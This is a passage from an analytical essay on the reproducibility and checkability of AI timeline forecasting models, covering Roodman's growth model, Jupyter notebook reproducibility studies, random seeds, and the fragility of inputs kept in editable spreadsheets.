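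By a rough calculation, if GWP followed a smooth path from 2019 to an explosion in 2047, it would double in about nine years, by 2028. At today's growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years, so the world economy would have to speed up a great deal very soon to stay near the median path. Because the forecast could fail this early, it is more useful than one that readers can't test for decades.

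Fitting the equation to data doesn't show whether it is the right equation. Roodman notes that his ranges account for random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters, but not for uncertainty about the model's structure. When he fitted the same equation to GWP per person, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. The median date also depends on which data he uses. Adding three observations from before 10,000 BCE moves it from 2047 to 2041, and then switching from ten-yearly to annual figures after 1950 moves it to 2060.

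Some of the data are assumptions too. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman sets income at $400 per person, a subsistence level. For later gaps before 1500, he assumes income rose along with population. To test the effect of errors in the early figures, he lowered or raised them in proportion to their uncertainty, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043.

This method doesn't transfer directly to the AI models. Nobody has trained an AI that can do all cognitive work, so there are no past training requirements to fit. And 36 observations couldn't determine the Full Takeoff Model's 66 inputs. Even for the world economy, Roodman describes a more realistic model with several variables as "too complex to identify", meaning that the data couldn't determine its parameters. Estimating parameters from data therefore favors small models, whereas modelers who rely on judgment can add as many parameters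 as they are willing to guess. The choice between estimation and judgment probably limits a model's structure more than the choice between a spreadsheet and Python does.

A model could use historical data to estimate inputs such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and leave the training requirement to judgment. But the historical record is often short. For example, METR's 11 measurements of time horizons could not show whether the AI 2027 curve had the right shape.

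### How often public notebooks still work

It is hard to tell from a model's language how difficult the model is to check. Outsiders criticized the AI 2027 script in detail within weeks, while the Full Takeoff Model, written in the same language, comes with a warning that its code is untidy. Roodman's equation fits on one line, but checking the probabilities behind it requires stochastic calculus, the mathematics of continuous random change.

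A reader may have to get the program to run before checking any of this. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub made with Jupyter, the most widely used notebook system. After removing duplicates and notebooks without a clear execution order, they tried to run 863,878 written in Python. Only 24% ran without an error, and only 4% reproduced their saved results, or about one in six of those that ran.

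Missing software packages were the most common problem, stopping 29% of the attempts. Another 15% failed because the code used an undefined name, and 13% because files were missing or inaccessible. Undefined names are common because a notebook's author can run its cells in any order and delete one after using it. The deleted definition stays in memory on the author's computer, so the author may not see the error that a reader gets.

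The 4% figure probably makes notebooks look worse than they are. Pimentel and colleagues ran each notebook's cells in the order its author had last run them, which can differ from their order on the page. A Jupyter forum post, also titled *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, argues that it would be better to restart the notebook and run every cell from the top. It also calls the study's definition of "same" results quite strict.

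More recent work finds that many failures are repairable. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, tested 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars. About 81% failed as published, often because of a missing package or input file that the original author probably had. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that 21.3% have faults that a suitable computer setup couldn't fix. They describe this figure both as a share of all the notebooks and as a share of those that failed, so it is unclear which they mean.

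They repaired some notebooks by having a language model invent the missing input data. That is reasonable for seeing how code works, but it would be useless for a forecast, because the program could run without errors and still print a meaningless date.

In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) automatically rebuilt the computing environments for 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers and ran each project in a container, an isolated package of software. This resolved two thirds of the earlier failures caused by missing or incompatible packages, but 54% of the notebooks reproduced their original output poorly, partly because of remaining errors and randomness.

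Most of these AI forecasting models draw random inputs. Two correct runs of such a Monte Carlo simulation will give slightly different medians unless the author fixes the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Without a fixed seed, a fair test is whether the medians differ by more than chance would produce, which should be about a quarter of a year for Davidson's median date. A strict comparison of outputs would count that harmless difference as a failure.

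These studies are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular forecasting model will work. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of the notebooks in the largest study were probably personal experiments. Cotra and Kwa wrote theirs for other people to use, but the same causes of failure apply to them.

### Inputs in an online sheet

The studies are even less informative about models whose inputs are in an editable online sheet. A notebook with a missing file usually stops with an error, but if someone changes a cell in the sheet that feeds the Full Takeoff Model, the program still runs and prints a different forecast. A test for errors would still pass. Comparing the new output with the old would show a difference, but not whether the sheet, the code or the random draws had caused it.

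Containers don't solve this problem, because they preserve the software but not a sheet stored elsewhere. Google Sheets keeps a version history, but only people who can edit a sheet can see it. If authors saved the sheet and the random seed alongside the code, an outsider could tell whether new assumptions or a new program had changed a forecast.

The spreadsheets in Cotra's model have a different weakness. People can edit their own copies and circulate them under the same name, and nothing in a cell shows that someone has overwritten it.

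### Public code and read code

The lack of reported mistakes in Cotra's code could mean that the code is right or that hardly anyone read it, since reviewers could comment at length on the anchors without reading the code. At least one critic read enough of the Full Takeoff Model's code to change a formula in it, and a reader of Kwa's notebook added bottlenecks to his model. People read the AI 2027 script most closely, perhaps because it was short, but also because the scenario had made its forecast famous.

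Rerunning code can't substitute for reading it, because an incorrect result can be reproducible, as *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) points out. Anyone who reran the original AI 2027 script also reran its faulty formula.

Roodman's code is also public, and he thanks five people, including Davidson and the growth economist Charles Jones, for comments on earlier versions of the paper, but this doesn't show that anyone checked the code. His two accounts also differ slightly. The probability that an economy starting in 10,000 BCE never explodes is about 1 in 6 billion in the technical paper and 1 in 100 million in the less technical version. Both numbers are too small for the difference to affect his argument, but a reader would need to rerun the right version of the code to find the cause.

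While assembling his data, Roodman found a much larger error in a paper Kenneth Weiss had published 36 years earlier, in 1984. Weiss estimated the prehistoric human population at 0.5 million, based on 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre. Those numbers multiply to almost 9.7 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained a mistake.
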